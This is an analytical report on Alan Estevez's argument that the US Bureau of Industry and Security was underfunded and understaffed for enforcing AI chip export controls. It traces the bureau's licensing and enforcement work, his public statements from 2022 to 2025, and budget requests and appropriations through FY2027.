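# Alan Estevez's argument that the US export control agency lacked the budget and staff for AI chip controls

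## What the Bureau of Industry and Security does and how its work grew

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the US Commerce Department agency that licenses and polices exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, including the advanced chips used to train and run AI models. Alan Estevez headed the bureau from April 2022 to January 2025, when it imposed the first country-wide limits on selling such chips to China. He told Congress and public audiences that the bureau's budget, staff and computer systems had not grown with its work. If he was right, some of the gaps in the chip controls result from underfunding, and Congress could narrow them by giving the bureau more money, without adding new restrictions.

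Estevez came from outside the export control field. According to his official Bureau of Industry and Security biography, he had spent 36 years at the Department of Defense, rising to principal deputy under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, and had then worked for Deloitte Consulting. In *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), the transcript of an event at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, he said that he was "not an export control lawyer" and that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had wanted someone with a national security outlook.

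### The three parts of the bureau

For most of its history BIS had two main units. Export Administration writes the rules, decides licence applications and works with other governments on common controls. Export Enforcement employs special agents with law enforcement powers, who investigate violations. It also employs analysts, and officers who check foreign buyers.

The third part, the office for information and communications technology and services (ICTS), is much newer. *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, dates the office to fiscal year 2022. Its staff look for ways foreign adversaries could spy or commit sabotage through products in the American supply chain. In January 2025, for example, BIS banned certain sales and imports of internet-connected cars with Chinese or Russian hardware or software.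 GAO treats this work as a separate mission from export control. This matters for any argument about resources because the office's money counts towards the bureau's total, but its staff don't license chips or visit buyers.

Export Administration also investigates whether imports of goods such as steel, cars or semiconductors threaten national security, and the president uses its findings as a legal ground for tariffs. Jeffrey Kessler, Estevez's successor, told a House committee in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026) that there had been more than a dozen such investigations in the current administration.

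### From application to licence

A US company that wants to sell a controlled chip to a buyer in China applies to Export Administration for a licence. The application names the goods, the buyer and the intended use, and estimates how much the company will ship over the life of the licence, generally four years. BIS staff screen the names against internal watch lists and refer the application to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Each department separately recommends approving the application, denying it, or returning it without action. An application is returned without action when it has a crucial defect that BIS cannot get corrected.

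BIS handles each application in its own unclassified system, while the other departments read it and reply in a classified system that belongs to Defense. The bureau's reports on the reliability of foreign buyers are on a separate classified website that few officials at Defense or Energy can open. Energy officials told GAO that they do not always know whether a report on a given buyer exists.

When the departments disagree, the case goes to an interagency panel called the Operating Committee and can then go to officials of assistant secretary rank. Estevez, in *Statement of Alan F. Estevez* (2022), told the Senate Banking Committee that only 0.14% of applications in fiscal year 2021 reached that level. The figure does not capture disagreements at lower levels. Officials from the reviewing departments told GAO that they had at times recommended denial just to trigger the dispute procedure,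 because it gave them information they could not otherwise see. Once the departments settle the matter, BIS records the decision, attaches any conditions and monitors whether the exporter complies with them.

The number of applications depends a good deal on the review policy. For some goods and buyers, BIS announces a presumption of denial, and companies then seldom apply. Estevez told the CNAS audience that applying would waste their time and the bureau's. Companies are more likely to apply under case-by-case review, so a looser policy can mean more work for the bureau. In January 2026, BIS moved exports to China of Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. BIS estimated in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) that the change would bring 100 more applications a year.

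That is very few compared with the nearly 38,000 applications BIS processed in 2023, but each one requires extensive documentation, so the number of applications is a poor measure of the hours of work they take. The exporter has to show that the sale will not delay any American customer's order and that its shipments to China will not exceed half of what it ships for use in the United States. An independent US laboratory has to test the chips. The exporter must also list remote users from China, Russia and six other places, and BIS has committed to checking the certifications routinely.

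### From selection to result: the end-use check

BIS grants licences based on what buyers promise, and it uses end-use checks to find out whether those promises are true. Officers carry out a pre-licence check while the application is open, to confirm that the buyer is genuine and the deal plausible, and a post-shipment verification after the goods have arrived.

BIS cannot visit every buyer, so enforcement analysts in Washington select the cases that look risky or that a reviewing department has asked about. An export control officer posted in the region usually makes the visit. Otherwise, an agent flies in from the United States or someone from the embassy goes. The visitor checks that the company exists at the address and does the kind of business it described. After a shipment, the visitor also checks whether the goods are still there and in proper use. In China, these visits require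 the government's cooperation.

The officer then reports one of three results:

- **Favourable:** the buyer and the use match what the exporter declared.
- **Unverified:** the officer could not establish the facts, perhaps because the host government never allowed the visit.
- **Unfavourable:** the officer found something wrong, such as missing goods or a false end user. BIS can respond by denying the licence, opening an investigation or restricting the buyer.

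If BIS cannot verify a buyer, it can put the buyer on its Unverified List. The buyer then loses access to licence exceptions (standing permissions to ship without an individual licence), and BIS must make a pre-licence check on every later application that involves it. BIS added 33 Chinese parties in early 2022 after checks that it could not complete. Since October 2022, it has also been able to move a company to the Entity List, the list of foreign parties to whom exports need a special licence, if a government keeps blocking a check for 60 days. This gave Beijing a reason to let officers in, but it also meant more visits for those officers to make. Each visit covers only one address on one day, and servers full of chips can be moved a week later.

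### Why each new control adds work

BIS officials gave GAO several reasons for their growing workload, some unrelated to chips. In March 2020 the bureau took over export controls on certain firearms from the State Department. A 2018 law also requires it to look continually for emerging technologies that need controls, and Estevez counted 38 new ones by July 2022. China and Russia added more to the workload than these changes did.

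The China rules of 7 October 2022 required a licence for any chip above set performance thresholds, whoever the buyer in China was. As Estevez summarised them at CNAS, the rules covered the most powerful chips for AI and supercomputers, the tools for making logic chips at 14 nanometres and below, the parts for building such tools, and the help that US citizens and residents could give to advanced Chinese production lines. The agency needs engineers to set these limits and staff to explain them. The clause about US persons surprised many companies, and within three weeks Estevez was assuring the audience that he had not been after "the billing clerk" and promising written guidance.

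Thresholds also go out of date. Nvidia designed chips for the Chinese market that fell just under the 2022 limits, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) redrew the limits a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). BIS revised the controls again in December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Licensing officers and agents have to apply all of that rule, which runs to about 46,600 words and amends eleven parts of the federal regulations.

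The foreign direct product rule further expands what BIS must control, since it extends US controls to goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. Estevez's example was a chip that a Chinese firm designs and expects TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, to produce. BIS had already applied a version of the rule to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in August 2020. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* describes some odd results. Suppliers needed licences to sell Huawei foreign-made office furniture and exercise equipment. An American company selling test equipment to a foreign factory also needed one if it knew the factory would use the equipment on products for Huawei, even though Huawei would not receive the equipment itself.

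Meanwhile, the Entity List grew from 218 Chinese parties in 2018 to nearly 600 by July 2022 and 787 at the end of 2023. Each addition requires evidence and an interagency decision, and creates licence requirements for anyone who sells to the listed party, even if that party is only a middleman. Licence applications involving listed Chinese parties rose from 5 in 2018 to 1,751 in 2021, when they made up about 28% of all applications for China.

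Those numbers are imperfect evidence for Estevez's case. Much of the jump came from two very large companies, Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, which BIS listed in 2019 and 2020. The share peaked before he took office and was down to 16% by 2023. The number of names on the list is therefore a poor guide to the licensing workload during his term, though each name gives enforcement staff another party to watch for evasion.

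The sweeping controls that BIS imposed on Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 strained the bureau's enforcement. By 1 July, US exports to Russia in the newly controlled categories had fallen by 95.9% from the same period a year earlier, so the work became stopping illegal trade. Estevez told the senators that his staff had already detained or seized 218 shipments worth $90 million, published a list of more than 150 aircraft they believed were flying in violation of the rules, and briefed over 3,000 companies and individuals. Officials were also coordinating with 37 other countries that had agreed to similar controls. The special agents enforcing the Russia controls also had to police chip exports to China.

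The chip rules have kept changing since Estevez left. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing scheme it had issued that January, and rescinded most of it on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). China can still buy H200-class chips under case-by-case licences, while anything more powerful faces a presumption of denial. However, the licensed trade has stalled because Beijing restricts imports and Nvidia has stopped shipping, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

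The same November rule closes a route around the controls by requiring a licence for chips bound for any data centre, anywhere in the world, that the exporter knows will supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. Exporters also need a licence for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary sees a heightened risk of diversion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), but BIS will receive the applications.

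### How the bureau gets its money

BIS depends on Congress to fund the staff for this work. Each year the president sends Congress a budget request for the fiscal year that begins on 1 October, and Congress passes an appropriation, a law that sets how much the agency gets. In an emergency, Congress can also pass a supplemental appropriation outside the yearly process. One passed in March 2022 included money for BIS's work on Russia, which the bureau could spend only until 30 September 2024. If Congress has not passed a new budget by 1 October, it can keep agencies open with a continuing resolution, usually at the previous year's funding level, and an agency that has requested new posts has to wait for them.

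## What Estevez said about money, staff and tools

Estevez gave his fullest account of the bureau's resources on 14 January 2025 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. This was six days before the Biden administration left office. CSIS published the transcript as *Reflecting on the Commerce Department’s Role in Protecting Critical Technology* (2024). It dates the event to 2024, but the event must have taken place in 2025 because Estevez discusses the AI diffusion rule, which BIS had announced the day before.

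Estevez said the agency's budget had barely grown since 2010, its licensing work had at least doubled, its number of staff had stayed the same, and its computers were too old for the job. He had made parts of this case before, but much more mildly at first.

### Money

At CSIS, Estevez said his budget had "essentially been flat" since 2010, apart from a small increase during a reform of export controls, when Eric Hirschhorn ran the bureau, and the money for the ICTS office. When Estevez arrived, that office had four or five people on loan, who had been told to set up a programme but given no funds for it. It received funding in early 2023 and had more than 80 people two years later. Because the office has a separate mission, he had good reason to leave it out of the comparison.

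He had given Congress a similar account ten months earlier, at a hearing on 21 March 2024 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman McCaul Delivers Remarks at Hearing on Countering China*, 2024). According to the trade newsletter WTTL, he testified that BIS was keeping pace despite a doubled caseload, antiquated systems and a budget that had been flat for ten years. The wording is the newsletter's, but it fits what he said at CSIS.

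Estevez did not make clear in either version whether he was adjusting for inflation. A budget that was flat in dollars would have bought less every year. If the budget was flat after inflation, the bureau could still afford about as much as before, and its difficulty came entirely from the extra work.

At CSIS, Estevez also did not mention the Ukraine supplemental, temporary money that gave BIS more to spend than its regular appropriation for most of his term. In July 2022, he had thanked senators for it and told them that it prepared BIS to "sustain and expand" its actions against Russia and Belarus.

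### Work

Estevez told the CSIS audience that licensing had "doubled or more" because BIS was controlling many more goods, and that the licences had also become more complex. *BIS and the U.S.-China Competition*, by the Foundation for American Innovation think tank, similarly reports that licence requests doubled over ten years to 40,000 a year. If applications double while the number of licensing officers stays the same, officers have half as much time for each application, when Estevez's point was that each one now needed more.

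He said the rules had also grown, from about 30 pages to 250. He did not say which rules he was comparing, and page counts depend on layout, so the figures are better read as an illustration than a measurement. BIS had issued one rule the day before he spoke and another that morning, and it planned two more for the next day. Since the invasion, it had also issued more than 50 rules on Russia and put about 500 Russian parties on the Entity List.

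Chips made enforcement harder in another way. In the past, he said, the job was to stop a big item from leaving the United States. Many of the goods BIS now controls are made elsewhere, so it controls them through the foreign direct product rule or agreements with allies. Chips are also harder to track than a large machine tool, although he pointed out that some AI hardware comes in fairly big units.

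At the March 2024 hearing, Estevez argued that a limit on chip performance for all of China was easier to enforce than a list of companies. He called listing companies "whack-a-mole" because the people behind them change and BIS has to go after the next one. With a performance limit, BIS doesn't have to work out which Chinese buyers have military ties, but it still has to write a long technical rule and catch people who smuggle chips through other countries.

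In a late 2023 talk at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), excerpted in the WTTL newsletter's *Estevez at CSET*, Estevez had already described how quickly such routes appear. He said companies near Russia that had not existed until March 2022 were now receiving unusual shipments, and that laptop exports to Armenia had risen by 12,000%.

### Staff

The staff numbers most often at issue come from the CNAS event of October 2022, three weeks after the first big chip rule. Estevez said, without complaint, that he had one export control officer in Beijing and 200 agents. He brought up the Beijing officer himself, to correct what he considered a myth in the press, and said the officer had "the weight of the federal government" behind them. Colleagues at the embassy, intelligence analysts in Washington and allied governments all helped, and the FBI and the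 Department of Homeland Security worked on the same cases as his agents.

A *Financial Times* reporter then asked whether such a huge rule required more people, in Washington or in Asia. Estevez replied that as a senior official he would "be remiss ever to say that I couldn't use more resources". He added that he could make smart use of what he had.

By January 2025 Estevez was asking outright for more agents (he called them "gumshoe") and more licensing officers, but he did not say how many. He said the number of people had stayed flat, which can only be true if he was again leaving out the ICTS office.

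BIS was also short of technical knowledge. Estevez told the CSIS audience that he had never made a semiconductor and that hardly anyone on his team had either. To learn what makes a good AI chip, he talked to Nvidia, AMD and Intel, to AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and to engineers in the Commerce Department office that was funding new American chip factories. Those conversations showed him that BIS had set the October 2022 threshold in the wrong place. His host, Gregory Allen of CSIS, pointed out that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a competitive model on H800s, chips that the first threshold had let through.

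This is the most concrete example he gave of a weakness in the bureau affecting the chip controls. But he did not say that a bigger budget would have prevented the mistake, and money might not have been enough. At CSET he said he would like to hire the way DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, does. It brings in scientists from laboratories, universities and companies for four or five years, and then they go back. To copy this, BIS would need more money and special hiring powers, which DARPA has and BIS lacks. DARPA also offers scientists the hardest problem in their field, whereas BIS would be asking them to explain how to regulate it.

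### Tools

Estevez's licensing system dated from before Hirschhorn's time in charge. When someone in the CSIS audience joked about having had Lincoln's computer, Estevez said he was working with McKinley's. He could not query the system for what BIS had granted a company before and after it went on the Entity List. Someone had to search for that history by hand, even though a licensing officer or an agent would want to see it.

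Estevez asked for a replacement IT system, tracking software for his agents (he named Palantir, the data analysis company, as an example), tools that map supply chains, and artificial intelligence.

Estevez had already raised the need for better tools at a CSIS event on 6 December 2022. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing ‘Better' End-Use Checks in China* quotes him as saying that one of his first reactions on arriving had been "woah, we need some automated tools". Allen and his colleagues had just published a report on what such tools could do. One would alert BIS to events that undermined a licence it had approved, such as a Russian company buying the foreign firm that held it. Another would link apparently unrelated companies, such as an Eastern European tractor maker that shared a phone number with a firm supplying engines to Russia's military. Staff searching by hand would easily miss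 such a match among tens of thousands of applications.

In October 2022 Estevez said that BIS was already working on open-source and supply chain tools. At CSET he said he wanted to see the bureau "using 21st century tools when I leave". He was still asking for them in his last week. He blamed a lack of resources, but government IT projects can be slow even when they have funding, and nothing he said helps distinguish between the two explanations.

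### Comparisons of the bureau's size with its mission

Estevez rarely compared BIS with anything else. At CSET he recalled his time at the Department of Defense, "where we never had enough money, we had a lot of money", and then said he needed resources to do his current job better. The contrast explains why BIS felt poor to him, but he gave no figures. In December 2022 he called the bureau "a good return on investment in national security", again without figures.

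Allen made more striking comparisons than Estevez did. At the 2022 event, Allen said that export control enforcement came down to "a few hundred men and women" overseeing hundreds of billions of dollars in trade. In January 2025, he said it felt as if Russian and Chinese smugglers' budgets had grown tenfold while Estevez's stayed flat. Estevez agreed that BIS needed more but did not repeat the tenfold figure, which was Allen's impression and not an estimate.

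The comparison with fighter jets also came from others. In its report on the March 2024 hearing, WTTL noted that an F-35 costs the government around $109 million, so the $223 million the White House was requesting for BIS would buy two. At a defence forum in December 2023, Commerce Secretary Raimondo had already compared the bureau's budget to the cost of a few fighter jets. Estevez did not use the comparison at CNAS, at CSIS or in his February 2023 testimony to the House.

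Estevez's claim that the work had doubled while the staff had not is much better evidence of a shortage than the comparison with the price of a jet. The comparison is a memorable way to show how little the government spends on export controls next to weapons, but the price of a jet has no bearing on how many people it takes to review 40,000 applications or inspect a data centre in Malaysia.

### How his case changed

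In his first year Estevez mostly defended what the bureau could already do. He suggested at CNAS that he had told Congress he could use more resources, but presented this as something any official would say. In December 2022 he said he would be "thrilled" to have more people and automated tools, and that his agents weren't "alone" because they worked with the FBI and the customs service.

The transcript, *Combating the Generational Challenge of CCP Aggression* (2023), shows that Estevez did not ask for more resources when he testified before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 28 February 2023. Gregory Meeks, the committee's top Democrat, said that BIS might need more resources for all the work Congress was giving it. Estevez told another member that he had a "fairly robust enforcement capability". When Representative Young Kim said that additions to the Entity List had fallen from 147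 in 2020 to 68 in 2022, Estevez disputed the trend and did not mention a lack of staff.

At the same hearing he said he thought he had the authorities (legal powers) he needed. This is consistent with his later requests, because an agency can have the powers it needs but too few people to use them.

The Republicans on the committee were mainly worried about which sales the government allowed, a problem that money would not fix. Michael McCaul, the chairman, complained that in six months BIS had approved licences worth $60 billion for sales to Huawei and $40 billion for sales to SMIC. Estevez answered that the Entity List was not a blanket embargo and that the rules for Huawei dated from the previous administration. A bigger staff could review those applications faster or more carefully, but would still apply the same policy.

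Others argued for more money more forcefully than Estevez did. In May 2023 Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official, told a House subcommittee that the bureau needed "at least a doubling" of its budget and Congress should perhaps consider quadrupling it. Several lawmakers agreed that the bureau needed more, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs More Resources, 'Culture Shift,' House Subcommittee Hears* (2023).

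By March 2024 Estevez was making a formal appeal of his own. He told the House committee that there were "a few realities" it should consider if BIS was "to sustain our current pace and effectiveness". He also reported an all-time high in criminal convictions and a record 1,500 end-use checks in fiscal year 2023. Because BIS set these records on a flat budget, a sceptic could reply that it does not obviously need a bigger one. Estevez argued that BIS could not keep going like this, which is plausible, but the records are not evidence of it, and they do not measure how many violations BIS missed.

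WTTL's *Raimondo Defends Commerce Budget on the Hill* reports that Estevez's superior, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, warned that House Republicans' proposed cuts for fiscal year 2025 would weaken efforts to keep critical technologies from China. Estevez said at CSIS that nobody argued harder for the bureau's resources than she did. He also said that both parties supported giving the bureau more, but that getting the increase through Congress was difficult.

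Taken literally, Estevez's early and late statements are compatible. He always said he could use more resources, and by 2025 the agency had more work and the supplemental funding had run out. But if the budget had been flat since 2010, it was already flat in October 2022, when he was reassuring reporters, so the change in tone must owe something to his situation. In 2022 he had just announced a major rule, and saying he could not enforce it would have undermined it. In 2025 he was leaving, and as Allen pointed out, any new money would go to his successor. That makes his request look less self-interested, although an outgoing official also has a reason to blame gaps in his record on a lack of funds.

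Estevez's reassurances in 2022 somewhat weaken his later case for more agents, but they have little bearing on his case for more licensing officers and a new IT system. The FBI can help with an investigation and embassy staff can visit a buyer, which makes up for some of the shortage of agents. Other agencies cannot run the bureau's licensing office or replace its computers.

In 2022 Estevez dismissed the idea that BIS lacked intelligence, citing its own analysts and its ability to give tasks to the intelligence agencies. In January 2025, however, he said that those agencies also needed more resources focused on technology, and that they would readily agree.

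## What the administration requested and what Congress appropriated

Every year from FY2022 to FY2026, Congress gave BIS a smaller regular appropriation than the president had requested. The gap was trivial in the year Estevez arrived and grew to about $32 million by the year he left. It then more than doubled because the Trump administration requested far more.

| Fiscal year | Request | Appropriation | Difference | Positions sought |
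|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $142.4m | $141.0m, plus $22.1m supplemental | −$1.4m before the supplemental | 455 (7 new) |
| 2023 | $199.5m | $191.0m | −$8.5m | 593 (145 new) |
| 2024 | $222.4m | $191.0m | −$31.4m | 587 (4 new) |
| 2025 | $223.4m | $191.0m | −$32.4m | 611 (26 new) |
| 2026 | $303.0m | $235.0m | −$68.0m | 830 (245 new) |
| 2027 | $450.0m | Undecided; stopgap at the 2026 rate until 11 December 2026 | – | 1,077 |

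### The Ukraine supplemental and the ICTS office

The White House sent Congress the first two of these requests before Estevez took office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2022 President's Budget Submission* (2021) requested only seven new positions, all for work on the information technology supply chain. Congress appropriated nearly the full amount requested. Three weeks after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, it added the $22.1 million supplemental.

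GAO found that BIS used part of that money to create 57 temporary posts. Over the next two years, it moved 56 of the employees in those posts into vacant permanent jobs, 30 in Export Administration and 26 in Export Enforcement. This let the bureau keep people who had learned the Russia rules, but it had to pay them from its regular budget, which soon stopped growing.

The Bureau of Industry and Security had many vacancies at the time. Its *Fiscal Year 2023 President’s Budget Request* (2022) lists 448 positions for FY2022, but its *Fiscal Year 2024 President’s Budget Request* gives the actual number that year as 392. Money may not have been the only obstacle to filling them, since federal agencies can also be slow to hire.

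The FY2023 request was much bigger, mainly because of the ICTS office, which accounted for $36.2 million and 114 of the 145 new posts. The other 31 posts would go to export control: 20 in enforcement, seven for licensing and compliance, and four to work with close allies.

Congress appropriated $191 million. The part of BIS that houses the ICTS office received about $10 million less than requested, which accounted for the whole shortfall. Export Administration and Export Enforcement together received $160.1 million, $1.5 million more than requested. BIS therefore got all the money the president had sought for export control in the year of the first big chip rule, although the White House had drawn up the request months before that rule came out.

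The one large increase of Estevez's term also came in FY2023, when Congress appropriated $50 million more than the previous year's regular appropriation. About half of the increase went to the unit that includes the ICTS office. The two export control units together gained $24 million, an 18% increase that fits poorly with Estevez's description of the budget as essentially flat.

### Two years at $191 million

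For FY2024 the administration requested an increase of $31.4 million. Over half of that, $16.9 million, would only have covered higher pay, rents and contract prices. Most of the rest was for the ICTS office, and $6 million was for better data systems. Congress again appropriated $191 million. The bureau estimated that continuing its existing programmes would cost $207.9 million, so it was almost $17 million short before it took on anything new.

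The FY2025 request, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2025 President’s Budget Request* (2024), included $32.4 million of new spending:

- $8.9 million to carry out President Biden's executive order on AI, partly through the ICTS office
- $8 million for export control policy work with other governments
- $8 million for export control officers in Finland, Taiwan and Latin America
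- $4 million for expertise on technologies, markets and trade, an area where Estevez admitted that his team was weak
- $3.5 million for computer systems

To make room for inflation, BIS proposed $18.2 million in cuts, including $5.3 million from information technology and telecommunications contracts. Even with full funding, the bureau would have lost more on those contracts than the $3.5 million it would have gained for its computers. The $3.5 million was meant to move information faster through the existing systems, but Estevez was asking to replace them.

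These documents weaken Estevez's case in one respect, because they show that Congress did not refuse him a large new force of agents; the president never requested one. The two requests that the White House submitted while he ran the bureau sought four new posts and then 26, of which two and then seven were for Export Enforcement. Estevez may well have wanted more, but the Commerce Department and the White House settle a bureau's request before Congress sees it.

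For FY2025, Congress extended the previous year's funding instead of passing a new Commerce budget. BIS therefore received $191 million for a third year, and its supplemental funding had expired by then.

### Why Congress held back

Some Republicans argued that the bureau's main problem was policy. In December 2023, after Commerce Secretary Raimondo called for more money, McCaul responded in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul, Stefanik, Gallagher Call On Commerce to Strengthen Export Controls*. He issued the statement with Elise Stefanik, who chaired the House Republican Conference, and Mike Gallagher, who chaired the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The three said Commerce had to reform before they would agree to work with Raimondo on additional resources.

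Their three examples were revoking Huawei's licences, putting subsidiaries of the Chinese companies BGI and Inspur on the Entity List, and cutting SMIC off from American technology. They said those steps were "not a matter of money, but political will".

They were largely right about the examples, since BIS can revoke a licence without hiring anyone. But that doesn't mean Congress should have withheld the money. A stricter policy needs people to enforce it, and SMIC would have had more reason to buy through middlemen if BIS had cut it off. The money Congress refused for FY2024 was for inflation, data systems and the ICTS office, none of which had much to do with Huawei's licences.

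General limits on spending also played a part. A 2023 law that ended a dispute over the federal debt limit capped annual appropriations for FY2024 and FY2025, and House Republicans proposed cuts to the Commerce Department for FY2025. An increase for BIS therefore had to compete with other agencies' claims, but it was small. The whole department received $11.1 billion for FY2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Bill Summary and Highlights*, and the $31 million that BIS did not get for FY2024 is about 0.3% of that. The caps made it easy to keep BIS's budget flat, but Congress could have found the money if it had made the bureau a priority.

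The bureau had supporters in both parties, as Estevez acknowledged, and outside Congress. In *Written Testimony for House Committee on Appropriations Subcommittee on Commerce, Justice, Science*, Hammond urged appropriators to fund BIS fully. He also wanted Commerce and GAO to report on the bureau's capacity so that Congress could judge whether BIS needed still more.

The Foundation for American Innovation called full funding of the FY2024 request prudent, noting that the total was less than 1% of the more than $50 billion Congress had given Commerce to support the American chip industry. It also described the $93.5 million for 247 enforcement positions as a modest increase. But Export Enforcement already had 247 positions, and the extra $7.7 million was an adjustment for rising costs, so the request would have put hardly any more agents in the field.

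### The $303 million request

The Trump administration initially gave BIS less than Congress had appropriated, withholding about $20 million in early 2025. Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025) puts the increase then proposed for FY2026 at $112 million above the enacted level, but also gives a figure of $132 million. The $20 million difference is consistent with the withholding, and the larger figure implies that BIS had only $171 million to spend.

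In May 2025 the same administration requested $303 million for FY2026. Nearly all of the increase was for enforcement, which would get $106 million and 226 posts to hire agents in the United States and more than double the number of export control officers abroad. Another $6 million would pay for 19 specialists, mostly engineers, in Export Administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* justifies the increases by the growth in licensed exports and the number of cases each agent was handling. It contains no separate increase for a new licensing system and otherwise keeps Export Administration's budget at its FY2024 dollar amount.

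Kessler, Estevez's successor, defended the request before a House subcommittee in June 2025. He presented it as a matter of national security in the AI race and called it the largest investment in the bureau's history, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge* also supported the increase, although the conservative think tank generally favoured cutting government at the time.

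The House Appropriations Committee proposed the full $303 million in July 2025. Three days later, the Senate committee approved $211 million, only $20 million above the FY2025 level, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025). Congress appropriated $235 million in *Public Law 119–74* (2026), which the president signed on 23 January 2026, nearly four months into the fiscal year. BIS may carry $94 million of that over into later years, so it does not have to spend everything by September despite the late start.

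BIS received $44 million of the $112 million increase it had sought. Most of that went to Export Enforcement, whose budget rose from $86 million in FY2024 to $122 million and whose staff grew by 52 positions, from 247 to 299. The request had included 226 new positions.

Spending limits alone don't easily explain the House committee's support. Republicans controlled the House throughout, but Congress refused a 16% increase under Biden and the committee then backed a 59% increase under Trump. The change of president and growing concern about chip smuggling probably both made a difference. The reforms that McCaul and his colleagues had demanded are a weaker explanation, because BIS loosened its policy on selling H200 chips to China in January 2026 and the same committee backed an even bigger increase four months later.

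### The FY2027 request and the claim that fines would repay it

For FY2027 the administration requested $450 million, a 91.5% increase. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* lists 290 more enforcement agents, 57 people to generate leads and prosecute cases, and 38 engineers who would assess whether goods need a licence and testify in criminal trials. The Office of Management and Budget's *Budget of the U.S. Government for Fiscal Year 2027* again called the investment the largest in the bureau's history.

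Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2026 that Export Enforcement was "spread too thin" and had more cases and leads than its staff could handle. He said the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger", but the request would only slightly more than double its positions, from 299 to 669. The request would also raise the unit's budget to $301 million and the number of its officials posted overseas from 25 to 65.

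Kessler agreed with Estevez that BIS had too few agents, but he described its past differently, saying that it had rubber-stamped licences and imposed weak penalties before Trump returned to office. In effect, he was telling Republicans that BIS had reformed and that they could now give it more money.

The plan does much less for Estevez's other requests. Export Administration would get $11.7 million for the 38 engineers, who would mainly support enforcement, and $20 million for investigations that can lead to tariffs. Kessler sought nothing extra for the ICTS office because he expected its workload to stay steady. The law firm Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* criticises the increase for going almost entirely to enforcement and hardly helping companies waiting for licences.

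Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also told House appropriators in April 2026 that new agents would pay for themselves, because they stop companies from breaking the rules and "then we fine these companies", Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* reported. The request put the cost of the 290 agents and 23 support specialists at nearly $152 million, or about $485,000 per person. Sheppard Mullin quotes Lutnick as claiming that agents bring in three to ten times their cost in fines every year.

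Even the low end of that range would require about $456 million a year in additional fines, more than the $324 million the bureau imposed in all of 2025. The 2025 total was nearly four times Export Enforcement's FY2024 budget, which may be where the claim comes from, but in 2024 the bureau imposed only $16 million, less than a fifth of that budget. A few settlements with large companies can account for most of a year's total, and there is no reason to expect such settlements to increase in proportion to the number of agents. Smugglers who work through shell companies may never pay. Stopping a shipment of chips can be worth an agent's salary even if it produces no fine, and this is a better reason to hire agents than revenue.

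Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, urged the leaders of both appropriations committees in an April letter to fund the whole increase. The House Appropriations Committee agreed. It approved the bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). We can infer little about support for BIS from the close vote, because the bill also funds the Justice Department and the space programme.

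The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026), would give BIS the full $450 million and let it keep $180 million of that until spent. It would cut funding elsewhere in Commerce, reducing the International Trade Administration, which promotes American exports, from $582 million to $440 million and the main research account of the National Institute of Standards and Technology from $1.25 billion to $1 billion. The committee had prioritized BIS in a way that Congress had not under Estevez.

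None of this was law by early December 2026. On 2 September the president signed a continuing resolution that runs to 11 December, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* keeps agencies at their FY2026 rates, which is $235 million a year for BIS.

Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that another extension is likely. Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Senate Appropriations Committee, said that nobody was talking about finishing the yearly bills, only about a stopgap into February or March. The administration has reportedly suggested 31 March. Half the fiscal year would then be over before BIS could start hiring the 290 agents. Until then, it would have to apply November's worldwide rule on data centres with the staff its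 FY2026 budget pays for.

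## How far the record supports the argument

### Money

GAO found that the bureau's yearly appropriation rose by 104% between FY2013 and FY2024, from about $94 million to $191 million, or by 52% after inflation. This seems to contradict Estevez's claim that the budget had been essentially flat since 2010. However, Democratic staff on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations had reached a conclusion closer to his in December 2024. Their report, *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine*, found that funding for the bureau's core export control work had stayed about level since 2010 after inflation.

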